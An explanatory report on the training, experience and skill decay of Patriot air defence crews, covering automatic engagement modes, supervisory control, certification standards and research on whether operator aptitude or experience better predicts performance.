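# Skill decay, personnel rotation and operator experience in automated air defence units

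## What does the crew of an automated air defence system do?

An automated air defence system is a group of radars, computers and missile launchers that can detect an incoming aircraft or missile, identify it and shoot it down with little human action. Patriot is the US Army's main such system, and the US Navy's Aegis does similar work from cruisers and destroyers. Both need a small crew to set the system up, monitor it and stop it when it is about to hit the wrong target.

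Patriot entered service in 1984 as a weapon against aircraft. Newer versions can also engage cruise missiles, loitering munitions (drones that circle before they dive) and ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches high into the air before they fall on their target at great speed. Eighteen countries operate the system, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS.

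*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how the work of US Army air defence crews changed. Anti-aircraft gunners found their targets by eye and ear and fired large numbers of shells at whatever threatened them. Guided missiles cost too much to use that way. From the mid-1950s the Army had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, while friendly fighters flew in the same sky. Computers took over more and more of this work. Patriot's designers then put part of the decision logic inside the weapon itself, whereas earlier systems had kept it in a separate command post.

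### The people at the controls

The basic firing unit is the battery, which has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. Three soldiers in the cabin operate the radar and launchers. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their posts, based on interviews with trainers and leaders and observation of crews at work.

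The tactical control officer runs the crew and usually makes the decision to fire. The Army gives the post to a lieutenant or a warrant officer (a technical specialist who has come up through the ranks), though Graves and his co-authors saw only lieutenants in it. Much of the job is talking to the battalion and neighbouring batteries, and updating the system with air defence plans, lists of planned friendly flights and orders on who may fly where. Soldiers call the central task "friendly protect", which means keeping the battery from shooting down its own side.

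The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant or staff sergeant, sits beside the officer. The assistant switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate", presses the "engage" switch and keeps count of the missiles. The researchers mostly saw more junior soldiers in this role, and in one unit a private routinely filled it. The third member of the crew handles communications and is not an air defender by trade. In good crews, the officer and the assistant learn each other's jobs because one of them will eventually have to do both.

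A battalion controls several batteries from its own cabin, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. The director coordinates the batteries but can operate their equipment remotely only to a limited extent, so someone else often has to carry out the director's orders. An Air Force authority ranks above the battalion. Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that this authority had kept the final say over any Patriot shot since the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, and much of what the public knows about Patriot crews comes from him and his colleagues.

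### One engagement, from radar to launch

The radar detects a moving object in its sector. The computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position and movement, and a symbol appears on the crew's screens.

The object must then be classified and identified. The computer classifies it as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, based largely on how it flies. Identification establishes whose it is, and the US Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* gives three possible results: unknown, friendly or hostile. Patriot can identify objects automatically or leave this to the crew.

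People matter most at this point because they can add information the radar lacks, such as a flight plan, a warning from the battalion, or word that a friendly patrol is due back. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Most did not find identification hard as long as they followed the procedure. The procedure includes enough cross-checks that no soldier has to identify a track alone. Identification becomes harder when the main radio link fails, or when several tracks, a system fault and a new order arrive together.

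The crew then applies the rules of engagement to determine whether the object is hostile and whether they may shoot at it. If both are true and the decision is to fire, the control station's computer sends a launch command by cable or radio, and a missile leaves its canister. The radar finds the missile and opens a two-way data link with it, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker picks the target up. Older Patriot missiles explode near the target, while the PAC-3 missile flies straight into it. The crew can abort at any point before impact.

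An early mistake affects every later step in this chain. If the computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile, the crew sees a missile on the screen and may never ask the questions they would ask about a jet.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A slow or confused crew may therefore let an attacker through in semi-automatic mode, or fail to stop the system from shooting down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

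Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who introduced supervisory control, ranked automation on a ten-level scale that runs from no computer help to a computer that ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion. Patriot's two modes match levels five and six quite closely. Although they are only one level apart, Hawley calls the move to automatic mode a discontinuity because that mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

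As a crude safeguard, the crew can keep a battery in automatic mode from firing by putting all its launchers on standby. But bringing a launcher back to ready then amounts to an order to engage any target the system already has. A tactical director who has forgotten that the battery is in automatic mode may believe the order only prepares for a shot. Hawley traces one of the 2003 shoot-downs to this misunderstanding.

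Crews use automatic mode mainly because of ballistic missiles. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, and a large salvo makes this even harder. Crews first used the mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles, and they still face ballistic missile attacks. In June 2025, Patriot units helped defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, in what the Pentagon described as the largest single salvo of Patriot interceptors ever, according to TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. Trusting the machine too little is also dangerous, because a crew that insists on approving every shot against a mass attack may approve some too late.

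Aircraft pose a different problem. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nuclear attack would have justified almost any risk of error, and there was little at that height to mistake for a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and damaged aircraft returning by the wrong route. Hawley calls the algorithms "brittle" in that setting because they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. His team's studies before 1984 supported the view that automatic mode did not suit ordinary air threats. The first guidance to units was not to use it, but the Army changed its position after 1991.

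One compromise is to use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for everything else. This helps, but it depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. If the computer misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the system handles the aircraft in automatic mode.

### Supervising a machine

What the crew does in either mode is, to varying degrees, supervisory control: the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. Drzymala and colleagues break this down for air defence. An operator has to

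- understand how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's own duties fit together;
- set the system up to match the mission;
- watch the data and read it correctly;
- respond properly;
- adapt when conditions change or something new turns up.

Deciding whether to fire is only a small part of the crew's work. Most of the time nothing happens. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This was only a slight exaggeration, since Drzymala and colleagues report stretches of 12 to 24 hours for operators on deployment.

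To use that one minute well, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a fast track appears, coming down towards the battery. Perceiving it is easy, but understanding it may mean knowing that a friendly patrol is due back on that line, or that interference has been producing false tracks all morning. Foreseeing what comes next means knowing that the battery is in automatic mode and will fire in a few seconds. This knowledge is called mode awareness. Some of the soldiers interviewed dismissed it as a problem that training already covers, while others worried that a lapse could end in friendly fire.

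The interviewers also had the soldiers rank eight problems by how badly each could hurt a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, ahead of tunnel vision, overload from doing two jobs at once and too much trust in the computer. Trouble taking in and combining critical information came second. These rankings are the opinions of a small group and do not measure anyone's performance.

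### Certified, current and able to judge

Armies use certification, a formal finding that a person or crew met a set standard on a given date, to decide who may operate the console. US Patriot crews certify through twelve numbered gunnery tables, which start with individual basics and end with high-intensity air battles. Table VIII, an intermediate stage, is the entry standard for a working crew. A sergeant in the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* says it is the table that qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy.

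Currency, a separate matter, means having practised a skill recently enough that the rules still permit its use. A pilot can hold a valid licence but lack the recent landings that aviation rules require before carrying passengers. The licence records past ability, so the landings serve as evidence that the pilot still has it.

A person at the console is not necessarily deciding anything. American policy requires "positive human control" of automated weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the phrase and that in practice a "warm body" at the controls can satisfy it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air*, set a stricter standard, under which soldiers rather than the system must make the final decisions, and uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation does not count. Similarly, meaningful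 human judgment is a decision about using force made by someone with the understanding, time and authority to refuse what the system proposes.

A lieutenant with full authority and plenty of time may not realise that the radar is showing a false track, while a veteran who sees the error at once may have only four seconds to act on it. During a ballistic missile raid there may be hardly any time to act, so the crew has to make most of its judgments earlier, when it sets up the system, decides whether to hand control to the computer and decides when to take it back. These judgments require the crew to foresee how the machine will behave in a situation that has not yet arisen.

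How far better crews can solve this problem is open to dispute, and Hawley himself became less confident that they could. In 2007, he and Mares argued that long practice on hard and surprising scenarios produces operators who can catch the machine's mistakes. By 2017, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, and he called it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If his later view is right, experience and practice will reduce errors only up to a point, and further reductions will depend on how engineers design the system and when commanders allow automatic mode.

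### Skill missing, lost and departed

When a crew fails to stop a bad engagement, "lack of skill" can mean three quite different things.

Operators may never have acquired some skills, and staying alert through a long, quiet watch is probably one of them. Drzymala and colleagues point out that soldiers need long monitoring periods to learn it but seldom get them before they deploy, so a soldier can arrive in a war zone fully certified but new to the most common part of the work.

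Operators can also lose a skill they once had through lack of use, which is called skill decay. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco name skill decay and loss of situation awareness as the two main kinds of problem that come with supervisory control. Hawley and Mares use one Patriot battalion's gunnery programme as their worked example, and it describes air battle skills as "highly perishable". This is a trainer's judgment, and the programme gives no rate of decay.

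A unit can also lose a skill that hasn't decayed, because the person who has it leaves. Patriot units depend heavily on a few experienced people who coach the others informally, and a posting order can suddenly remove one of them. Graves and colleagues found that batteries had no official post for a trainer. One battery, short of people after a series of personnel moves, had given the duty to a junior soldier who was good at teaching.

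Skills that have faded, skills that were never learned and the loss of experienced people can all look the same at the console, but they call for different remedies. A refresher course can restore a faded skill, but it will do little for someone who never had it, and more practice for newcomers does not restore what a departed warrant officer knew about why the radar malfunctioned in the heat. Telling these problems apart requires testing the same people repeatedly. A soldier who scores badly at the end of training never learned the skill, while one who scores well then and badly six months later has lost it. If everyone still in the unit scores as well as before but the crews perform worse, the cause is probably the departure of experienced people.

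## How much training and experience do the crews have?

A crew's skill depends first on how long its members have trained for the job and done it. The most detailed public figures are twenty years old. They come from *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), which compared the preparation of US Army Patriot operators with that of Israeli Patriot operators and American air traffic controllers. An Army board of inquiry into the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 had already called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

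### The 2006 comparison

A new US officer took about four months of Patriot training in the basic course for air defence officers. The officer could then qualify as a tactical control officer and run a crew after as little as four more months of on-the-job training in a unit, or about eight months in all. An enlisted soldier spent 19 weeks at a school for Patriot fire control operators, where maintenance took up more than half the time. The soldier could then qualify as a tactical control assistant after as little as four months in a unit, or about nine months in all. The researchers pieced these figures together from conversations with people who knew the training, and the answers varied. The totals are closer to a minimum than an average because they count the shortest time in a unit.

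Israeli operators began with four months of training, which made them low-level tactical control assistants. At that grade they could watch inside the control station under supervision and do other jobs around the battery. They remained low-level assistants for four months to a year, depending on how quickly their skills improved. After two more months of training, they reached the high-level grade and became squad leaders.

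The best of these sergeants could become officers. They took a three-month basic officer course and a four-month air defence course, then returned to their unit as low-level tactical control officers, who did not serve on crews that answered real alerts. After a year in the unit with a great deal of simulator training, they could earn promotion to first lieutenant. They could join a three-officer alert crew only after a further two months of tactics training, which made them high-level officers. Operators also had to keep passing practical examinations after they certified.

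En route air traffic controllers guide aircraft between airports. Candidates first had to pass aptitude tests. They then spent four months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, largely on simulators, with roughly two instructors for each student. One instructor coached while the other checked particular skills, and most instructors were retired controllers. Trainees then served an apprenticeship of two to three years at the centre where they would work, with the longer apprenticeships at centres with more complex airspace. Before working alone, they had to meet the performance standard and convince a mentor that they were ready. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, though experienced ones could finish it faster.

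Adding up the steps gives these totals:

| Job | Courses | Time in a unit or centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 4 months | 4 months or more | about 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19 weeks | 4 months or more | about 9 months |
| Israeli enlisted operator (high level) | 6 months | 4 to 12 months | 10 to 18 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer (high level) | 15 months | 16 months or more | at least 31 months |
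| US en route controller | 4 months | 24 to 36 months | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues concluded that the Israelis and the aviation authority prepared people for more than three times as long as the US Army did. This holds for Israeli officers and for controllers, but part of the officers' gap arises because the Israeli figure of 31 months includes at least ten as an enlisted operator, a job new American lieutenants had usually not done. Counting from the start of officer training, the Israeli needed 21 months and the American eight. The difference was smaller among enlisted operators, where the fastest Israeli took only about a month longer than the American.

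The content of the training differed more. Israeli training for both posts covered only the air battle, while most of the hours in the American enlisted course were spent on maintenance. The Israelis also kept newly trained officers off alert crews for more than a year, whereas an American lieutenant could be running one within four months of reaching the unit.

The controllers are less comparable to Patriot crews because they handle live traffic on every shift. A month of apprenticeship gives them a month of real practice, whereas a Patriot crew can finish a deployment without one engagement. The comparison also doesn't measure how well any of these people performed, so it can't show that the longer training routes produced better operators. Hawley and colleagues did not claim to know the right length of training. They did report the aviation authority's observation that trainees who had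 spent time at a centre before their formal training got through it faster and were less likely to fail. This bears on the order of training as well as its length.

### Conscript operators

Israel relies on conscripts, and in 2006 compulsory service for men lasted three years. An enlisted operator who took 10 to 18 months to reach the high-level grade therefore had 18 to 26 months left to serve at that grade. An officer who qualified after 31 months would have had only five months of compulsory service left, so the officer route made sense only because Israeli officers sign on for longer.

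Conscript crews can be more experienced than volunteer crews. On these timetables, an Israeli conscript near the end of service had spent longer in the job than many American volunteers had when they first took a seat in the control station. Because the term is fixed, trainers know how long they have each person, and the Israelis chose to spend a large part of that time on preparation. The drawback is that nearly everyone leaves when the term ends.

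These figures are also old. Israel has changed the length of compulsory service since then, and announced in 2024 that it was retiring its Patriot batteries. There is little comparable public information about conscript air defence crews in other countries.

### One battalion's deadlines

The estimate of four months' training in a unit becomes more concrete in the programme of one US battalion, the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, which Hawley and Mares described in 2007. It set three deadlines, all counted from the day a soldier arrived:

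- Within 90 days, the soldier had to finish the basic gunnery tables, know the basic tactics and the system's capabilities, and fight a low-intensity simulated air battle as part of a crew.
- Within 180 days, the soldier had to reach Table VIII, the entry standard for a working crew, by fighting a medium-intensity battle with a designated crew.
- Within 270 days, the soldier had to finish all twelve tables.

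Soldiers then did refresher training, reading and tactical seminars for as long as they stayed in the battalion. A soldier who arrived straight from the 19-week course and used all the time allowed would reach Table VIII about ten months after starting school, and the top standard after about thirteen. The nine-month estimate for an enlisted operator therefore describes someone who progressed slightly faster than the battalion required.

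The first 90 days partly repeated what the school had already taught. People in the units told the researchers that school graduates were supposed to have completed the basic tables before they arrived, but the units' own trainers generally did not think the graduates met that standard, and had the same complaint about new officers. Hawley and Mares did not say whether the trainers were right, but recommended going over the basics again, especially if more than a month had passed since the course. If the trainers were right, units spent some of the eight or nine months reteaching material from the school.

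Many of the experts interviewed called Table VIII a learner's permit. A crew at that level could cope with straightforward situations but might struggle when appearances were misleading.

### Is 5,000 hours the right yardstick?

Hawley and his co-authors used research on expertise to judge whether eight or nine months is enough. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote in 1993 that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers, including the psychologist Anders Ericsson, put the figure for becoming an expert at 10,000 hours. Hawley and his co-authors attributed the difference to how "expert" is defined, and used the lower figure.

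Norman described three phases of learning. The learner first accumulates facts, then turns them into skill through long practice under a coach, which takes most of the hours. In the last phase, the learner reorganises this knowledge, mainly through study and reflection, into a better understanding of how the whole system works. A Patriot operator who has gone through only the first two phases may run every drill correctly and still not see why the system has mislabelled a track.

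Norman equated the minimum of 5,000 hours with two years of full-time effort, which means practising 48 hours every week with no holidays. At 40 hours a week, it takes about two years and five months. Eight months at that rate gives about 1,400 hours, or 28 per cent of Norman's minimum, and nine months gives about 1,560.

Even these totals are too high, because they count every working hour as practice. Less than half of the enlisted course, or fewer than 400 hours, dealt with the air battle. Four months in a unit would add about 700 hours if the soldier did nothing else, so a newly qualified assistant may have had no more than about 1,100 hours of relevant training. The Israelis' 31 months come to about 5,400 hours at 40 hours a week, close to Norman's figure, but that total includes other work around the battery. Hawley and colleagues were comparing time on the calendar with hours of practice,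 which are different measures.

Norman's estimate also includes time after a first certification. Hawley and Mares stress that the hours are cumulative, so school, on-the-job training and special courses all count. On that reading, the Army could certify someone after nine months and still produce an expert if that person stayed at the console and kept learning for about another year and a half.

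The quality of the hours also matters. The research behind these numbers concerns deliberate practice, in which a coach watches closely, corrects mistakes and has the learner try again. Much of the unit training Hawley and colleagues saw was closer to what they called free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or much feedback. They also found that a scenario lost its training value after about three uses with the same people, who by then recognised it and played to beat it.

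Nearly ten years later, Graves and colleagues watched two Patriot battalions train with an expert evaluation team before going overseas. The crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a review. This was much closer to deliberate practice. But situations that required a decision beyond putting tasks in order came up only once or twice a day, and the crews spent most of their time practising procedures. When a crew did badly, it repeated the same scenario or a close variation, and tended to apply the same steps again.

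Researchers have since disputed how much practice hours explain. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled the results of 88 studies. Deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance between people in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and only about one per cent in the professions. It also explained less in unpredictable activities, such as handling an aviation emergency, which resembles the hardest moments of a Patriot crew's work. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted hours that were not deliberate practice by his definition.

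These results make 5,000 hours a poor pass mark, because there is no good reason to think an operator becomes safe at that point or that two operators with equal hours are equally good. But the results don't show that 1,100 hours is enough. The pooled studies are about why some people perform better than others. If nearly everyone in a profession has already practised a great deal, differences in hours will explain little of the difference in performance, even though everyone needed the practice.

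In 2005 and 2006 a unit trained for an Army test of new Patriot software, written partly to fix faults that had appeared in 2003. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported that the unit completed its training events but that its soldiers and crews missed their performance objectives. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. This was one unit learning one upgrade, so the result doesn't show how many more months of training would have been enough. It does show that the same amount of training can become inadequate when a system becomes harder to use.

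### Did the crews become less experienced?

According to Hawley, the Army reduced the experience level of its operating crews after the 1991 Gulf War and cut individual and crew training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had still not fully corrected many of these deficiencies.

Training improved in some ways after 2003. Trainers added incidents like the ones in Iraq to their scenarios and began teaching operators how to question the system's classification of a track. But the Army mostly fitted these changes into the old courses instead of redesigning them, and neither school nor unit training became much longer. Operators still left air battle jobs before they were truly proficient, which Hawley blames on routine personnel practices.

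Hawley gives no numbers for any of this. Without figures for average console time (months spent in a job that involves fighting the air battle at the controls) in 1990, 2003 or 2017, nobody outside the Army can check how far experience fell or whether it has recovered. His account deserves some weight because he had studied Patriot since before it entered service and had warned about its automatic mode in 1992. But he moved to other projects at the end of that year and returned to Patriot only in 2004, so he may not have seen the cuts as they happened. The account is also a personal essay by someone whose warnings the Army had ignored.

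Hawley's 2007 review had already reported that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in both battery and battalion control stations. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, also list lack of operator expertise among the causes of Patriot errors, but they take this largely from Hawley's work, so it adds little independent support. They say more than Hawley does about growing calls across the US services to shorten initial schooling and send people to units sooner, partly to save money and partly because units needed trained soldiers. Shorter schooling leaves more of the teaching to the units, and they note that peacetime units often can't offer practice at wartime intensity.

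### Newer figures

The best newer figures come from research by Graves and colleagues between 2014 and 2016, when the enlisted course lasted 20 weeks, one week longer than in 2006. An undated Fort Sill page, the U.S. Army's *AIT Advanced Individual Training*, also gives 20 weeks, after ten weeks of basic training. School time for enlisted operators has therefore hardly changed, which fits Hawley's account.

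Officers may have received less Patriot training than before. Their basic course began with six weeks and three days of general leadership and combat skills. Another 12 weeks covered air defence, but that included short-range weapons as well as Patriot, since most new lieutenants went to units that had no Patriots. The Patriot share must therefore have been under 12 weeks, compared with the four months that Hawley and colleagues reported in 2006, though the two descriptions may not cover exactly the same training. The officers' course was also the shortest of the Army's three basic courses for Patriot personnel, even though officers would run the crews.

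Warrant officers take much longer to qualify. The Army picks them from mid-career sergeants who have stood out for their knowledge of Patriot and have at least two years of leadership experience. It prefers candidates who have also spent two years in a post such as tactical control assistant. Their basic course lasts 35 weeks, including six or seven on tactics. Four who were about to graduate when the researchers met them had between six and eleven years of enlisted service.

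Patriot units contain very experienced people, but lieutenants held the officer's seat in the crews that Graves and colleagues watched. The researchers saw no warrant officers serving as battery trainers either. Several warrant officers said they had run crews in the past. The observations covered a few units over a short period, so they may not be typical.

The researchers also tried out a training program on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg and asked how long each had been in their current post. The average was 14.6 months, but a few long-serving soldiers pulled it up, and 11 of the 20 had been in post for six months or less. Four had been there for 15 to 24 months and four for two and a half to five years, while one gave no usable answer.

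Thirteen of the 20 soldiers were tactical control assistants, and 13 were specialists, a rank below sergeant. At least 11 had reached Table VIII or higher. When the computer mistakes a jet for a missile, the most important skill is working out how to counter the wrongly classified track. Six soldiers said their training had always required them to do this, eight said often, three occasionally and three never.

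A sample of 20 from one brigade cannot represent the whole force, and this one included no lieutenants, who usually decide whether to fire. Time in a current post is also a poor measure of console time, because someone three months into a job may have done the same work elsewhere for years. Years since school can overstate console time, because the Army sends most graduates of the enlisted course to other work in the battalion first. Someone five years out of school may have spent most of that time away from the console.

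No public dataset shows how much experience current Patriot crews have. The 2006 comparison describes training from twenty years ago, and the newer figures are about a decade old, so neither covers the operators who faced Iranian missiles in 2025 or those who have joined since. This gap matters because experience seems to affect performance. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found that experience was the most consistent influence on performance after an operator's aptitude score. Units probably hold much of the data needed. For example, the battalion with the 90-, 180- and 270-day deadlines kept a progress form for every soldier and another for every crew.

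## Do more experienced operators perform better?

The most direct test is a 1992 study of 315 enlisted Patriot soldiers by Orvis and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Of the soldiers, 218 were serving in Patriot units and 97 came from the school for new operators. They took written tests and fought four simulated air battles on a Patriot trainer: one defending a single point, one defending a wider area, one mixing different kinds of defence, and a battalion scenario.

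The researchers scored each soldier on hits to the defended sites, hostile aircraft destroyed, missiles used to destroy them, and survival on the battlefield. They then estimated how much each score depended on the soldier's aptitude, months of experience as an operator, recent simulator training, posting (overseas or in the United States), and whether the soldier belonged to a unit or the school.

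### Aptitude came first

The measure of aptitude was the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the US military gives to recruits. It ranks them against other young people and sorts them into categories, from I (the highest) through II, IIIA and IIIB to IV. RAND's *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (2005), a review of this kind of research, gives the predicted scores for each category. Moving up from IIIB to IIIA lowered predicted hits on defended sites from 13 to 12 out of a possible 28, and raised predicted kills from 45 to 48 out of 78. It also used one fewer missile for every ten "tactically correct" kills. Each step makes a small difference, but the gap between the top and bottom categories is larger. A category I soldier could expect 10 hits and 53 kills, and a category IV soldier 14 hits and 42 kills.

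The review also lists what it calls probabilities of success, such as 68 for battlefield survival in category I and 26 in category IV. These numbers fit the study's other results much better as percentile ranks, which would mean that a category I soldier does better than about 68 per cent of the group, not that the soldier has a 68 per cent chance of surviving.

Orvis and colleagues' best-known finding is that one step up in aptitude category had at least as much effect as a year of operator experience. They also found that operator and unit experience were the most consistent influences after aptitude. The regression results that RAND reprints show how the two findings are compatible. The table below converts some of these results into standard deviations, a measure of how widely the soldiers' scores were spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average operator from the 50th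 percentile to about the 58th. The conversion treats an aptitude step as 20 percentile points, roughly the distance between the middles of neighbouring categories.

| Outcome | One aptitude step | One more year as an operator | Belonging to a unit, not the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield survival | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Protecting sites, mixed battle | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Tactical kills, mixed battle | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
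| Saving missiles, mixed battle | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

(RAND's table labels the experience measure "operator year", but its formula counts months. Only months fit the published finding, because otherwise an aptitude step would have been worth more than ten years of experience.)

Another year on the job improved survival and site protection slightly less than one aptitude step did. Its effect on kills and on saving missiles was too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison with aptitude counts experience only as years on the job. The study also compared soldiers in units with soldiers from the school, and that difference was often larger than an aptitude step.

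The sum of the two estimates better reflects the effect of early experience. A soldier with a year in a unit would score about 0.58 higher on survival than an equally able student with no experience, about the same as moving up two aptitude categories. The same soldier would score about 0.27 higher on protecting sites in the mixed battle, or roughly one category. In the point-defence battle, the two estimates nearly cancel out, so the soldier would be no better than the student at protecting the site.

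The results were also uneven across the 13 combinations of battle and outcome. A common rule of thumb is to take an effect seriously if it is at least twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The effect of aptitude was that large in 11 of the 13 combinations, that of unit membership in seven and that of months of experience in three. Recent simulator training improved results in four and worsened them in one. So the evidence that experience matters comes more from the difference between operators in school and those in units than from any steady improvement afterwards.

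In a second RAND study from 1992, John Winkler and colleagues found a similar gap among three-person Army signal teams, which had a limited time to get a communications system working. According to RAND's review, teams with an average aptitude in category IIIA had a 63 per cent chance of success if they came from active units and 40 per cent if they had just finished training. Unit teams one category lower had a 47 per cent chance, still better than that of the higher-aptitude newcomers.

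### What the battles did not test

None of these outcomes measures whether an operator noticed that the computer was wrong, which is a serious gap because stopping bad engagements is a large part of the crew's job. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes Patriot's main human failing in the 2003 war as the operators' loss of "effective control" over decisions to shoot. An operator who accepted every recommendation could have scored well in the 1992 battles if the computer had labelled the tracks correctly, but the same operator could shoot down a friendly jet that the computer had labelled as a missile.

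The study measured success against aircraft, but Patriot crews now spend much of their effort on ballistic missiles, for which they may use automatic mode. Experience could matter less in that mode because the computer does more of the work, or it could matter more because the crew has to make its main decisions beforehand. We can't tell which from the 1992 scores. All the subjects were enlisted, so the scores also don't cover the lieutenants who usually decide whether to fire.

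Comparing soldiers who have different amounts of experience at one moment can also confuse learning with selection. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek (2019), in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, point out that people choose whether to stay in the forces, and that this choice probably depends partly on their ability. If weak operators leave early, those who remain will look better even if experience has taught them nothing. If the Army instead promotes its best operators away from the console, experience will look less useful than it is. A study would have to follow the same soldiers over time to separate the two effects.

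The comparison between units and the school has the same weakness. Soldiers in units had done real work on the system, but they may also have differed from the students in motivation, and some of their weaker classmates may already have dropped out. The gap is large enough that experience probably had some effect, but it may not explain all of the difference.

### Can bright recruits replace experienced ones?

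Orvis and colleagues concluded from the comparison with aptitude that higher-scoring soldiers need less training and experience. This would appeal to the Army because it can choose recruits by test score on their first day, whereas experience takes time to build. But a battery commander can't raise the aptitude of soldiers already in the unit and can instead give them more practice.

The regression also assumes that each point of aptitude and each month of experience adds a fixed amount, whoever the soldier is, so it doesn't test whether experience helps slower learners catch up. Horowitz and colleagues cite an analysis that suggests it might, based on Army units at the National Training Center, a large exercise area in California. Higher aptitude scores predicted better performance among inexperienced soldiers, but not among those with at least 20 months of experience. Either experience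 made up for lower aptitude, or the low scorers who stayed that long had other strengths. Horowitz and colleagues think it's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. If the first is right, choosing bright recruits matters most in units where people don't stay long.

Equipment design can also change the trade-off. In a study of tank crews in the 1980s, commanders and gunners with high aptitude scores shot much better than those with low scores in the old M-60 tank. In the newer M-1, the two groups shot almost equally well. Horowitz and colleagues think the M-1 was probably easier to use, which would have helped low scorers most, but they warn against concluding that aptitude no longer mattered.

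Patriot's controls have also changed since 1992. The U.S. Army's *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* describes a version that soldiers began testing in June 2022, with a more user-friendly interface meant to shorten training. If it works as intended, aptitude and experience may now both matter less for operating the console. But easier controls may not help operators tell when the computer has misread a track. The upgrade that Army evaluators assessed in 2005 and 2006 had also demanded more of its operators.

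In the tank study results that RAND reprints, which cover 1,131 observations, gunners who had spent more months in that position on the tank scored higher, but years in the Army had no clear effect. The benefit of time in position was small. Doubling it was associated with a score less than 2 per cent higher, while doubling the gunner's aptitude score was associated with a gain of about 15 per cent. Still, the pattern supports measuring Patriot operators' experience by console time rather than by rank or length of service.

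Good teaching can also outdo long experience. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a computer tutor for Navy information technology technicians, modelled on expert human tutors. Horowitz and colleagues report that graduates of its 16-week course did considerably better at real repair tasks than graduates of the usual 35-week course, and also beat specialists with an average of 9.2 years in the fleet. This was a designed experiment, so it is stronger evidence than most comparisons of veterans and newcomers. But technicians soon find out whether a repair worked, while a Patriot operator who correctly holds fire may never learn what the track was, which makes the operator's job harder to teach by the same method.

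### Routine tasks and rare ones

Experience often matters most on difficult work. In a 1981 study of Air Force maintenance crews, reviewed by RAND, the most junior people needed about 2.4 times as many hours as the most senior to trace complex faults, counting their supervisors' time. For simple corrosion prevention, they needed only about 1.5 times as many. If air defence followed this pattern, experienced operators would have the greatest advantage when a track was ambiguous.

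The one experiment that tested something close to this with Patriot teams found the opposite. Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998), in *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, gave teams two kinds of aircraft identification task: one they regularly trained for, and a rarer one that was more demanding because the team had conflicting information about an unknown aircraft. The researchers compared the second with the situation aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

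The researchers expected communication training to improve performance on both tasks. It sometimes improved how the teams communicated, but it did not improve their results on either task. The number of hours a team had worked together had the largest positive effect on both communication quality and performance, but only in the routine task and not in the one with conflicting information.

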